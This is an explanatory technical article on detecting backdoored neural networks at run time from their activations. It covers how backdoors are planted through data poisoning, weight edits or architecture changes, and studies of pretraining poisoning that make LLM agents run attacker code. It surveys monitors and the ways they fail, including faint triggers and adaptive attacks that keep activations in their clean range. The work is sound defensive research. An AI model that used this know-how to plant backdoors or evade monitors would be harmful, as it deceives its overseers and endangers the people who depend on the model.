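# Detecting backdoored neural networks at run time from neuron activations and the flow between layers

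## Backdoors, activations and what a run-time monitor does

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a pattern, word or feature the attacker chose. On all other inputs the network does what its users expect. For example, a road sign classifier might read ordinary stop signs correctly but report a speed limit when a stop sign has a small flower sticker on it. One safeguard is a run-time monitor, a program that reads the network's internal values while the network is in use and raises an alarm when an input produces unusual ones.

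Run-time monitoring relies on the fact that a trigger must change the network's internal activations to change its output. The evidence is mixed on whether that change is always unusual enough to detect.

### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, each made of neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The sum is the neuron's pre-activation, and the function's output is its activation. The most common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The list of all the activations at one layer is the hidden state. A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has a hidden state for each token at each layer.

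Take a toy classifier that receives three pixels x₁, x₂ and x₃, with brightness from 0 to 1, and answers A or B. Its one hidden layer has three neurons with these pre-activations:

z₁ = 2x₁ − x₂  
z₂ = 2x₂ − x₁  
z₃ = 4x₃ − 3

Each activation h is the larger of z and 0. The score for A is h₁, and the score for B is h₂ + 3h₃. The network outputs whichever has the higher score. Suppose also that the third pixel is in a corner that is dim in all ordinary pictures.

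The picture (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) gives pre-activations of 1.6, −0.5 and −2.6, so the hidden state is (1.6, 0, 0). Class A scores 1.6 and class B scores 0, so the network outputs A. Brightening only the corner pixel, to 1, raises the third pre-activation to 1. The hidden state becomes (1.6, 0, 1), and the network outputs B, which now scores 3 to A's 1.6. The third neuron carries a backdoor. The bright corner is its trigger, and B is the target class, the wrong answer that the attacker wants.

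As long as the corner stays below 0.75, the third neuron outputs zero and the network gives the same answers as it would without that neuron. Testing on ordinary pictures therefore can't expose the backdoor, however many are used, but inspecting the hidden state of one triggered input would. Real networks have far more neurons and seldom confine a backdoor to one of them, so monitors differ widely in what they look for.

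### How a backdoor gets in

In *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) sort backdoors by where the attacker inserts them. In data poisoning, the attacker adds examples containing the trigger to the training data, often with a wrong label, and the model learns the backdoor during ordinary training. An attacker with access to the finished model can change its weights directly. An attacker can also modify the architecture, which defines how the model's parts connect, by adding a branch that stays inactive until the trigger appears.

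Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, tested all three methods on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The trigger was a tiny checkerboard in one corner. A network without a backdoor scored 81.4% on clean pictures and 77.8% on pictures with the checkerboard. Poisoning the data left clean accuracy at 81.2% but cut accuracy on triggered pictures to 10.1%, about what random guessing would give. Altering the architecture gave similar results, 80.2% and 10.0%. Editing the weights directly worked less well, giving 77.0% and 19.6%. These figures are from the best of 50 attempts for each method, and a real attacker could also pick the best of many attempts.

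The three kinds of backdoor differ more in what removes them. When Bober-Irizar and colleagues wiped the weights and retrained the network on a new data set, the backdoors from poisoning and weight editing disappeared, but the architectural one remained. It is less clear how often architectural backdoors occur outside laboratories. Childress and colleagues report that a commercial scanner examined 4.47 million versions of publicly shared models and raised about 352,000 findings of all kinds, including dormant branches that resemble architectural backdoors. Nobody has publicly shown that any of these branches can be triggered, so the survey classes them only as suspicious.

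Three kinds of trigger recur in tests of monitors. A fixed trigger is the same pattern on every input, such as a white square in a corner. An input-dependent trigger takes a different form on each input, as when a program restyles each photograph to look as if it were taken at sunset. In a source-specific backdoor, the trigger works only on inputs from chosen classes, so a sticker might make the network classify stop signs as speed limit signs but have no effect on other signs.

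Ordinary accuracy tests miss all of these, because a backdoor must pass them to succeed. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) say that an attacker must keep accuracy on clean inputs close to that of an honest network and make the trigger work with high probability. BadNets, one of the first backdoor attacks, met both conditions in 2017. In a network that reads handwritten digits, its trigger worked more than 99% of the time, and accuracy on clean digits fell by only 0.17%. A defender who knew the trigger could test for it, but would already know most of what detection is meant to find.

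### The threat to language models today

Language models train on enormous amounts of text from the public web, where anybody can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) shows that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. Researchers had for years measured poisoning as a percentage, which made large models look safe because even 0.1% of their data is more text than most attackers could place. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly weights), and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 planted the backdoor in models of every size,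 even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

The result comes from simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour, according to Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study. Souly and colleagues did not test whether such backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

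In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used a full, clean post-training process to turn each model into an agent that carries out commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker. The more worrying of the two triggers was an ordinary file path containing a certain company's name, because a user's own request might include it. After post-training, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts with this trigger, and on 10.5% of prompts with the other trigger, a string of rare characters.

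General benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean model averaged 58.3%.

Hu and colleagues' main experiments poisoned 0.1% of the text, or roughly half a million documents, so the two studies together do not show that 250 documents can hijack an agent. With 2,500 documents, the rare-character trigger worked in at least one of 32 tries on only 1.4% of prompts, and in a single training run. Most attempts to get text into a training set also fail. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulates how comments on web pages pass through crawling and filtering, and estimates that one attempt on a random page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data. At that rate, 250 documents need some 190,000 attempts, which automated posting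 could manage, and half a million documents need several hundred million.

It is also unclear whether larger models are more at risk. Hu and colleagues found that the attack grew stronger with every increase in size. Graf and colleagues planted a milder preference for one company over its rival, with no trigger, and found that larger models lost more of it in post-training. The effect of size may well depend on what the attacker plants. Either way, a developer can no longer assume that a small amount of poisoned data is harmless or that later training will remove its effects.

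### Three defensive jobs

The word "detection" covers three jobs in this field, and papers do not always keep them apart.

Screening training data means finding the poisoned examples and removing them. Only whoever trains the model can do this, and it does not help against an attacker who changes the weights or the architecture. Scanning a model means examining the finished network before use and deciding once whether it contains a backdoor. Anyone who holds the model can try this, though cryptographers have proved that some backdoors evade any practical scan. Run-time monitoring means scoring each input during use and deciding whether it has set off a backdoor. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes one such monitor, compares it to a firewall for models already in service.

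The three jobs are easy to confuse because they can all use a network's hidden states. Spectral Signatures, a well-known defence from 2018, analyses hidden states to clean a training set. The usual labels don't help much. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, classes nearly 60% of them as "post-training", which covers both scans and monitors. It also distinguishes offline defences, which run without a time limit, from online defences, which run while the model is serving users, and that distinction is more useful here.

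A hospital or carmaker that buys a trained network usually has no access to the training data and may lack the means to repair the model, but it can still use a monitor to check inputs at run time. In principle, this check does not depend on how the backdoor was inserted.

A run-time monitor, however, can catch a backdoor only when the trigger arrives, so a year without alarms may mean that the model is clean or that nobody has used the trigger yet. For an agent like the one Hu and colleagues built, a single successful attack is enough to do the damage, so the alarm has to come before the command runs. The monitor also delays every answer. It raises some false alarms too, as *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out for run-time defences in general.

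The monitor must read the network's internal values, so a company that offers a model through an online service could run one, but a customer who reaches the model only through that service could not. The monitor also needs a trusted set, a small collection of inputs believed clean, as its baseline for normal behaviour. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) assume that the defender receives the trained weights and a trusted set, knows nothing about the training, and must judge each input as it arrives. Abad and colleagues call the trusted set a standard assumption in the literature. Its size varies a good deal, and Le and colleagues require as few as two clean examples per class.

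Some monitors need more than these terms allow. *AntidoteRT* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022), an early system that reads neuron values near the end of an image classifier, also requires some triggered inputs with their correct labels. These make detection easier, but somebody must already have encountered the attack to supply them.

### The common recipe

Most monitors that learn from clean inputs alone follow the same steps.

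1. Run the network on the trusted set and record the activations at one or more layers.
2. Fit a description of normal to those records. It may be a range for each neuron, an average with a measure of spread, or simply the stored hidden states.
3. For each new input, record the same values and compute an anomaly score, a number for how far they depart from the description.
4. Compare the score with a threshold fixed in advance, usually from the scores of trusted inputs.
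5. If the score is below the threshold, let the answer through. If it is above, block the answer or pass the case to a person or a slower check.

Suppose the trusted set for the toy network holds four pictures, with hidden states (1.6, 0, 0), (1.4, 0, 0), (0, 1.5, 0) and (0, 1.2, 0). Let the anomaly score be the distance from a new hidden state to the nearest stored one. Each stored state is within 0.3 of another, so 0.3 is a reasonable threshold. A new clean picture with hidden state (1.5, 0, 0) scores 0.1 and passes. Lighting the corner of the same picture changes its hidden state to (1.5, 0, 1), which scores about 1.0 and sets off the alarm.

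But a clean picture that is rather dark, with hidden state (0.9, 0, 0), scores 0.5 and also sets off the alarm. The monitor measures only distance from four examples, not whether a backdoor caused that distance, and the examples do not cover everything that is normal.

Published monitors mostly differ in the second and third steps. Le and colleagues measure how widely the clean hidden states of each class spread at every layer, and they score an input across all the layers together. Lyons Keenan and colleagues make many small changes to the weights and check whether the network's loss (its measure of error) on the new input rises and falls together with its loss on trusted ones, so their score does not use activations. Monitors can also differ in the last step. After an alarm, AntidoteRT blanks out the pixels it identifies as the cause and runs the network again. In one example, a backdoored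 classifier put a road sign in class 28, and the second run gave the correct class, 25.

### How to measure a monitor

Suppose a test contains 100 triggered inputs and 1,000 clean ones, with this result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered inputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean inputs | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of triggered inputs flagged, 90 out of 100, or 90%. Many papers call it recall. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs flagged by mistake, 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are right. Here the monitor raised 140 alarms and 90 were right, so precision is 64%, and it would fall steeply if triggered inputs were rarer than they are in this test. The F1 score combines precision and the true positive rate into one number:

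F1 = 2 × precision × true positive rate ÷ (precision + true positive rate)

For the table it comes to 0.75.

All four numbers depend on the threshold. Raising it lowers both false alarms and catches. The AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random triggered input scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two triggered inputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean inputs score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the triggered input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The measure is useful for ranking methods, but an operator has to run the monitor at one threshold, and a method with a high AUROC can still have a poor true positive rate at a false positive rate the operator can tolerate.

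The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the network does what the attacker wants, so it measures the backdoor rather than the monitor. For classifiers, Guo and colleagues exclude inputs that already belong to the target class, because the attacker's chosen answer is correct for them. For language models, the rate also depends on the number of tries. A rate counted over 32 tries, like that of Hu and colleagues, is at least as high as the rate for a single try. If a monitor blocks every input it flags, the attack success rate can be no higher than the share of triggered inputs it misses, which is 10% in the table.

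## Unusually high values in single neurons

The simplest run-time monitor checks each neuron separately and raises an alarm when an activation is far above that neuron's usual range. It would work perfectly on the toy network, because only the trigger activates the third neuron. Real backdoors rarely have a neuron that responds only to the trigger, but ordinary training often produces one that responds mainly to it.

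### Why a trigger tends to cause large activations

Suppose an attacker puts the same white square on pictures of cats, ships and trucks and labels them all "horse". The square is the only thing the pictures have in common, so training strengthens the connections that lead from the square to the horse class. These connections have to become strong because a truck with a white square still has wheels and a cab, which raise the truck score. The network outputs "horse" only if the square adds more to the horse score than the rest of the picture adds to the truck score. In the toy network, class A can never score more than 2, and a fully lit corner adds 3 to class B.

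*Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as overfitting. Poisoned training produces abnormally large activations and an abnormally large margin between the highest and second-highest class scores.

The argument shows only that the trigger's total effect must be large. A class score is a sum over many neurons, so a hundred slightly raised activations can add as much to it as one very high activation. Only experiments can show whether backdoors concentrate in a few neurons.

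### The largest activation rises most

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, trained one backdoored network, an AlexNet, to recognise 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The trigger was a small square. They recorded the 128 neurons of the last convolutional layer, with and without the trigger, and summarised each image's activations in three ways:

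L1 = |h₁| + |h₂| + … + |h₁₂₈|  
L2 = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h₁₂₈²)  
L∞ = the largest |h|

All three measures were higher when the trigger was present, and L∞ rose the most, as one would expect if a few neurons accounted for most of the increase. For example, if 128 neurons all have an activation of 2 and one of them jumps to 20, L1 rises by 7% and L2 by 33%, but L∞ becomes ten times as large.

Xu and colleagues used the finding to repair the network. They pruned neurons (fixed their output at zero) if their activations exceeded a limit, and gradually lowered the limit. At their preferred setting, the attack success rate fell from 81.6% to 48.4% and clean accuracy from 96.9% to 95.2%. The attack still worked almost half the time, so some of the backdoor evidently lay in neurons with lower activations.

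The pruning rule also transfers badly. *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) tested it against seven attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, and six still succeeded at least 88% of the time.

### Two populations in one neuron

Zheng and colleagues had more success by comparing each neuron with itself. They looked at pre-activations, since ReLU hides the negative part of the distribution. Using 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with and without the trigger, they found that a typical ordinary neuron gives nearly the same spread of values in both cases. In a typical backdoor neuron, the triggered pictures form a second population, away from the clean one. They model a neuron's pre-activation z over the poisoned training set as a mixture of two Gaussians (bell curves):

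z ~ (1 − ρ) N(μ, σ²) + ρ N(μ′, σ′²)

Here ρ is the share of training examples with the trigger, μ and σ² are the mean and variance on clean inputs, and μ′ and σ′² are the same quantities on triggered inputs. In an ordinary neuron, the two curves nearly coincide. This assumption is based on observation, and the paper states that its methods work only where it holds.

A defender who has the poisoned training data can look directly for neurons whose values form two populations. Zheng and colleagues rescale each neuron's values to the same variance and compute their differential entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest for a single Gaussian. Backdoor neurons should therefore have low entropy.

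A defender with only the finished model and some clean pictures needs another clue. Many image networks use batch normalisation, a step that rescales each neuron's values and stores their mean and variance from training. If the training data contained triggers, the stored figures for a backdoor neuron describe the mixture, and they will not match figures computed from clean pictures. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the mismatch:

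D = ln(σₛ/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μₛ)²) / (2σₛ²) − ½

where μₛ and σₛ are the stored mean and standard deviation. Suppose a neuron's clean values have mean 0 and variance 1, its triggered values have mean 5 and variance 1, and 10% of the training examples carried the trigger. The stored mean is then 0.5 and the stored variance 3.25, which gives D = 0.28. For an ordinary neuron D is close to 0.

Pruning the neurons that stood out on either measure cut the success rates of the seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from between 94% and 100% to at most 9%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. For several attacks, ten clean pictures were enough to find the neurons. The hardest case was Refool, which uses a natural-looking reflection as its trigger. On a larger data set, it still succeeded 17% of the time after one method and 24% after the other. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because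 its two populations lie closer together. They did not test backdoors that an attacker inserts by changing the weights directly.

Both papers used the finding mainly to prune neurons, and work on language models continues to do so, as in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026). A run-time monitor usually has only the trusted set for comparison, so it can only measure how far each reading is from that neuron's clean values.

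### One neuron is easy, ten thousand are not

Suppose a neuron has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3 on the trusted set, and on a new input it reads 6.2. The usual score is the distance from the mean in standard deviations:

(6.2 − 0.8) / 0.3 = 18

If the clean values are roughly Gaussian, a value 18 standard deviations above the mean almost never occurs by chance, and a detection threshold of 3 standard deviations would easily flag it.

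The difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which neuron to watch. A Gaussian value lies more than 3 deviations above its mean with probability 0.00135. That is rare for one neuron, but a monitor that watches 10,000 of them should expect

10,000 × 0.00135 = 13.5

chance alarms on every clean input, and 27 if it also counts unusually low readings. If the neurons are independent, the chance that a clean input raises no alarm at all is about one in 700,000. A monitor built this way would flag everything.

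The obvious repair is a higher threshold. To keep the chance of any false alarm on a clean input at 5%, the probability p for each neuron must satisfy

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p of about 0.000005, or one in 200,000. For a Gaussian this corresponds to about 4.4 deviations. The neuron at 18 deviations still stands out, so the repair costs nothing when the trigger produces one very extreme reading. It does cost something when the trigger moves a neuron by only 4.

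Both assumptions behind the figure of 4.4 are doubtful. *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023) points out that activations in some layers can be highly skewed. In an exponential distribution, which has many small values and a long tail of large ones, about 1.8% of values lie more than 3 standard deviations above the mean, so 10,000 neurons with this distribution would give about 183 chance alarms per input. A threshold of 4.4 standard deviations would still give about 45.

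Neurons are not independent either. An unusually dark photograph can push hundreds of them out of range together, so false alarms come in bursts. A monitor can avoid both assumptions by recording the highest score from each trusted input and setting the threshold so that only 5% of those maxima exceed it. This takes a few hundred trusted inputs, whereas measuring a one-in-200,000 event separately for each neuron would take hundreds of thousands.

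Published monitors mostly deal with the problem in other ways, either by narrowing the search to a few suspect neurons or by counting the neurons that are out of range and ignoring an alarm from any single one.

### Neural Cleanse: watching the suspects

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) scans image classifiers for backdoors and uses the result to build a run-time filter. The defender needs the model and a set of correctly labelled clean images.

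1. For each class, search for the smallest patch that makes the network put every image into that class.
2. Compare the sizes of the patches. If one is far smaller than the rest, treat it as a reconstruction of the trigger and its class as the target class.
3. Add the reconstructed trigger to clean images, and rank the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much their activations change.
4. Keep the top 1% of neurons. For each new input, average their activations and raise an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold set on clean images.

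In six backdoored networks, the reconstructed trigger raised the average activation of these neurons to between 3.5 and 7.3 times its clean level, and the attacker's real trigger raised it to between 4 and 12 times that level. In the traffic sign network, for example, the average rose from 43 on clean images to 304 with the real trigger.

When Wang, Yao and colleagues set all but the top 1% of neurons in the layer to zero, the attack still worked. Yet to disable the backdoor in the traffic sign network, they had to prune about 30% of the layer, because lower-ranked neurons could take over. This favours monitoring over pruning, since monitoring requires finding only some of the neurons that react to the trigger, while pruning requires finding nearly all of them.

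Four of the six networks were backdoored by ordinary data poisoning. At a false positive rate of 5%, the filter missed fewer than 1.7% of triggered images in each. The other two were backdoored with a method called Trojan Attack, which ties the trigger to chosen neurons. The filter missed 4.3% of triggered images in one and 28.5% in the other, probably because the reconstructed trigger and the real one activate somewhat different neurons.

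So the filter depends on the reconstruction, which can fail. In the traffic sign network, the scan no longer found the trigger when the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture. A later test by Usman and colleagues, described below, got worse results even with small squares.

### AntidoteRT: learning the pattern from examples

AntidoteRT uses inputs known to contain the trigger to find the relevant neurons. It extends an earlier tool, Prophecy, which learned patterns of neurons that are on (above zero) or off. Usman and colleagues replaced the fixed cut-off of zero with a threshold for each neuron, because two positive values can affect the output very differently.

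The system first runs the network on labelled test images, some containing the trigger, and records the activations in the last layer before the output. It marks each image with the class the network predicted and whether the prediction was right. A decision tree, which sorts examples with a series of yes-or-no tests, then learns rules that separate right predictions from wrong ones. One rule might be that neuron 12's activation is above 3.1 and neuron 40's is at most 0.7. In a backdoored network, the trigger causes most wrong predictions, so the wrong-prediction rule that covers the most images points to the target class. At run time, the system flags any image that satisfies a wrong-prediction rule for that class.

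Usman and colleagues tested this on three data sets with a white square as the trigger, and ran the Neural Cleanse filter on the same networks. They also gave Neural Cleanse the true trigger, to separate failures of reconstruction from failures of the filter. The table shows the share of triggered images each method flagged.

| Method | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
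| AntidoteRT, learning from 25% of the spare triggered images | 86.5% | 83.1% | 95.4% |
| AntidoteRT, learning from 1% of them | 54.2% | 75.8% | 91.8% |
| Neural Cleanse, reconstructed trigger | 79.7% | Wrong target class | 0% |
| Neural Cleanse, true trigger | 83.4% | 53.5% | 86.5% |

AntidoteRT kept false positives below 2% throughout. The zero for Neural Cleanse on traffic signs is not directly comparable with the original result because the two tests used different thresholds. The original figure allowed 5% false alarms, while in the retest the filter raised none on clean signs. But the threshold can't fully explain the zero, because the filter caught 86.5% with the true trigger, also without false alarms. Most of the loss on that network came from a poor reconstruction of the trigger.

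The comparison favors AntidoteRT because it learned from images with the same trigger it was later tested on. For the digits, it had 50 triggered examples (1% of the spare images), more than most defenders would have, and it still missed nearly half of the attacks.

AntidoteRT also worked on an input-dependent trigger. It flagged 88.3% of photographs restyled to look like sunset, while Neural Cleanse flagged 6.1% of them. AntidoteRT's false positive rate was 2.8%. Blanking out the suspicious pixels restored the right answer for fewer than 5% of the triggered pictures, as expected when the trigger covers the whole image. The check added about 0.07 seconds per input.

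### BadActs: counting readings outside the clean range

*BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) needs only clean examples and monitors every neuron. The tests used BERT, a small language model with 110 million parameters, as a text classifier. BERT has 12 blocks with 768 output neurons each, or 9,216 in all. With that many neurons, some can have unusual values by chance and cause false alarms.

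From the clean examples, BadActs estimates a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each neuron i. For a new text it computes the share of the n neurons that lie within 3 deviations of their means:

score = (number of neurons with |hᵢ − μᵢ| ≤ 3σᵢ) / n

A low score is suspicious. If the values were Gaussian, about 25 of the 9,216 neurons would fall outside the range by chance on a clean text, and the score would be about 0.997. The threshold already accounts for these chance outliers because it is based on the scores of clean texts.

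Yi and colleagues tested BadActs on 16 combinations of four data sets and four kinds of trigger: rare words, a fixed sentence, a Bible-like style and a particular sentence structure. BadActs had an average AUROC of 0.958. The next-best method, which measures how far a text's hidden states are from those of clean texts, averaged 0.861. BadActs did best in 13 of the 16 combinations. Its lowest AUROC was 0.854, for the sentence-structure trigger in a collection of hate speech and other posts. The average changed little with the width of the range. It was 0.940 at 2 standard deviations, 0.961 at 4 and 0.920 at 5.

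In their main tests, Yi and colleagues set the threshold to flag 20% of clean texts. They could accept this rate because BadActs still lets the model answer flagged texts, after moving the out-of-range activations back into a learned clean range. Clean accuracy averaged 93.1%, against 94.3% for models without a backdoor. The attack success rate after this correction averaged 23.9%, but reached 58% for the style trigger on film reviews. An operator who blocks flagged texts would need a threshold that flags fewer clean texts, and would catch fewer attacks as a result.

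The paper also tests an adaptive attack that trains the backdoor to keep activations close to their clean values. Accuracy on triggered texts after the correction fell by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the trigger. The attack reduced the overall distance between triggered and clean texts, but some neurons stayed far outside their clean range. This is decent evidence that these backdoors rely on particular neurons, although the test covered one data set and measured the correction, not the detection rate.

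Subset scanning is a more flexible way to count unusually high activations. Speakman and colleagues introduced it for neural networks in 2018, and *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* (2020) describes the calculation. Each neuron's p-value is the share of clean activations that exceed its activation on the new input, which requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The method then searches for the group of neurons with the greatest excess of small p-values. Among 10,000 neurons, about 10 should have a p-value below 0.001 by chance, so 40 would be suspicious even if none was extreme enough to raise an alarm alone.

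The scan can also cover several inputs at once. *Deep Mining* (Speakman et al., 2020) found that the scan's power to detect altered images grew as they made up more of the test set, because they disturbed the same neurons. Both of these tests used adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network that has no backdoor, so they do not show how well the method detects backdoors.

### An agent that walks into lava

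Researchers have extended neuron monitoring from classifiers to image generators and to agents that learn by trial and error. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, trained an agent to cross a small grid without stepping into lava. The backdoor made it walk into the lava when lava squares formed a cross. This trigger is hard to spot in the input because every part of it belongs to the normal game. In another game, Breakout, a defence that cleans the agent's input had removed a white square but not a trigger that looked like a missing brick.

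The monitor resembles BadActs but uses percentiles instead of standard deviations. Vyas and colleagues recorded activations in 10,000 episodes without the trigger and took the middle 96% of each neuron's values as its normal range. They flagged an episode if too many neurons fell outside their ranges. This caught 92% of triggered episodes with 3% false positives, and the best AUROC was 0.98. The 92% is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best of 720 combinations of range and count limit, tested on one agent with one trigger. Still, the result shows that a trigger made of ordinary parts can produce unusual activations.

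### When no neuron stands out

The chessboard trigger tested by Wang, Xiang and colleagues is a faint pattern over the whole image, with a strength of 3 on a brightness scale of 255. Without a defence, it worked 99% of the time on CIFAR-10, yet it raised the network's internal activations only slightly above their clean levels. An earlier defence that caps large activations cut the success rates of five other attacks to below 10%, but the chessboard trigger still worked 82% of the time on average.

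A trigger can have a large effect on a network and still be nearly undetectable by a monitor that checks neurons one at a time. Suppose it raises 1,000 of 10,000 independent Gaussian neurons by half a standard deviation each. The expected number of readings more than 3 standard deviations above the mean rises from 13.5 to about 18, which is hard to tell from chance. But if the next layer adds up those 1,000 neurons, the sum rises by almost 16 of its own standard deviations.

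Wang, Xiang and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the combined effect. They ran each image through the original network and a copy with capped activations, and flagged the image if the margin shrank by an unusual amount. When they used this test and corrected the answers for flagged images, the chessboard trigger succeeded less than 1% of the time. Other monitors score a whole layer together, for instance by Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how neurons normally vary together.

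Large language models may present the same difficulty. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining, so that a Latin phrase switches its output from English to French. The trigger's signal travels in a subspace separate from the model's normal processing of language identity. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), a study of the same family of models, puts more weight on the possibility that such backdoors reuse the model's normal machinery, in which case a detector of abnormal activations could miss them. Neither account requires any single neuron to take an extreme value. A direction in a subspace can combine thousands of neurons, so a signal can be strong along it while every neuron stays within its range on clean inputs.

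## Unusual combinations of activations within a layer

Some monitors score a whole layer at once, to catch combinations of activations that clean inputs almost never produce.

### Two neurons that normally rise together

Suppose two neurons each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on clean inputs, and a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. One input produces the activations (2, 2) and another produces (2, −2). In both cases each neuron is an unremarkable 2 standard deviations from its mean, and the Euclidean distance from the mean is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. But (2, 2) is ordinary for this pair, while (2, −2), with one neuron high and the other low, almost never occurs.

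The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account by measuring how far a hidden state is from the mean relative to the normal spread in that direction:

D = √((h − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here h is the hidden state and μ is the mean hidden state on clean inputs. S is the covariance matrix, a table with each neuron's variance on the diagonal and, in every other cell, a measure of how two neurons vary together. For two neurons with readings a and b, the formula becomes

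D² = (a² + b² − 1.8ab) / 0.19

This gives a distance of 2.1 for (2, 2) and 8.9 for (2, −2).

The distance is best at detecting triggers that push the hidden state in a direction in which clean inputs hardly vary. It is much less effective at detecting the trigger described earlier that raises 1,000 of 10,000 independent neurons by half a standard deviation each. That trigger adds 250 to D², which averages 10,000 on clean inputs with a standard deviation of about 141, so the increase is less than 2 standard deviations. The trigger's effect is hard to detect because the distance also includes the chance variation in every other direction.

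### Learning normal combinations from few examples

A defender estimates μ and S from the model's hidden states on the trusted set. In a classifier, each class usually gets its own μ, since pictures of cats and trucks produce quite different hidden states.

S is hard to estimate because it is large. For a layer of 512 neurons, it contains 131,328 distinct variances and covariances. If the trusted set has fewer inputs than the layer has neurons, the hidden states do not vary in some directions, and S has no inverse.

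Estimating S accurately takes many more trusted inputs than neurons. Suppose the clean values are Gaussian and the defender estimates S for 512 neurons from 1,000 trusted inputs. With the true S, D² would average 512. With the estimated S, it averages 511 on those 1,000 inputs but about 1,050 on new clean inputs, because the estimate fits the original inputs too closely. A threshold set on the same 1,000 inputs would therefore flag nearly every new input. Setting the threshold on separate trusted inputs avoids this, but the distance is still less accurate than with the true S.

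Three common remedies are to compress the hidden state to fewer dimensions, to add a small constant to the diagonal of S, and to subtract each class's mean and estimate a single S from all classes together. The last remedy assumes that all classes vary in the same way.

### From cleaning training data to scoring inputs in use

Two 2018 methods for screening training data, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, popularized looking for backdoors in whole hidden states.

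Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the observation that a backdoored network can reach the same answer for different reasons. It classifies an ordinary speed limit sign by the features of speed limit signs, but a stop sign with a trigger by the features of stop signs plus the trigger. Their method looks for this difference in the last hidden layer:

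1. Train the network on the suspect data and record the hidden state of every training example.
2. Group the hidden states by label and compress each to ten dimensions, because distances become less informative when there are very many.
3. Split each group into two clusters.
4. Decide whether one cluster is poisoned. The most reliable test was to retrain the network without that cluster and see whether the new network assigned its examples to a different class.

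With 10% of each class of handwritten digits poisoned, clustering the activations separated poisoned from clean images with nearly 100% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels was 58.6% accurate, so the separation came from the network's processing. The method, which needs no trusted set, also found all the poisoned examples in tests on traffic signs and film reviews, without false alarms.

Spectral Signatures looks for a single direction instead of two clusters. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, take all training examples with one label, subtract their mean hidden state, and find the direction v in which they vary most. Each example's outlier score is

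τ = ((h − μ) · v)²

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the network. This works because poisoned examples that differ enough from the clean ones stretch the data along the line between the two groups, so v points roughly along that line.

Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which this is enough. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If the squared distance between the two group means is at least 6σ²/ε, some cut-off on the score puts less than a fraction ε of each group on the wrong side. For a class that is 5% poisoned, the means would have to be about 11σ apart. The score may still separate the groups when their means are closer than this. The number of examples needed to apply the condition grows with the number of neurons.

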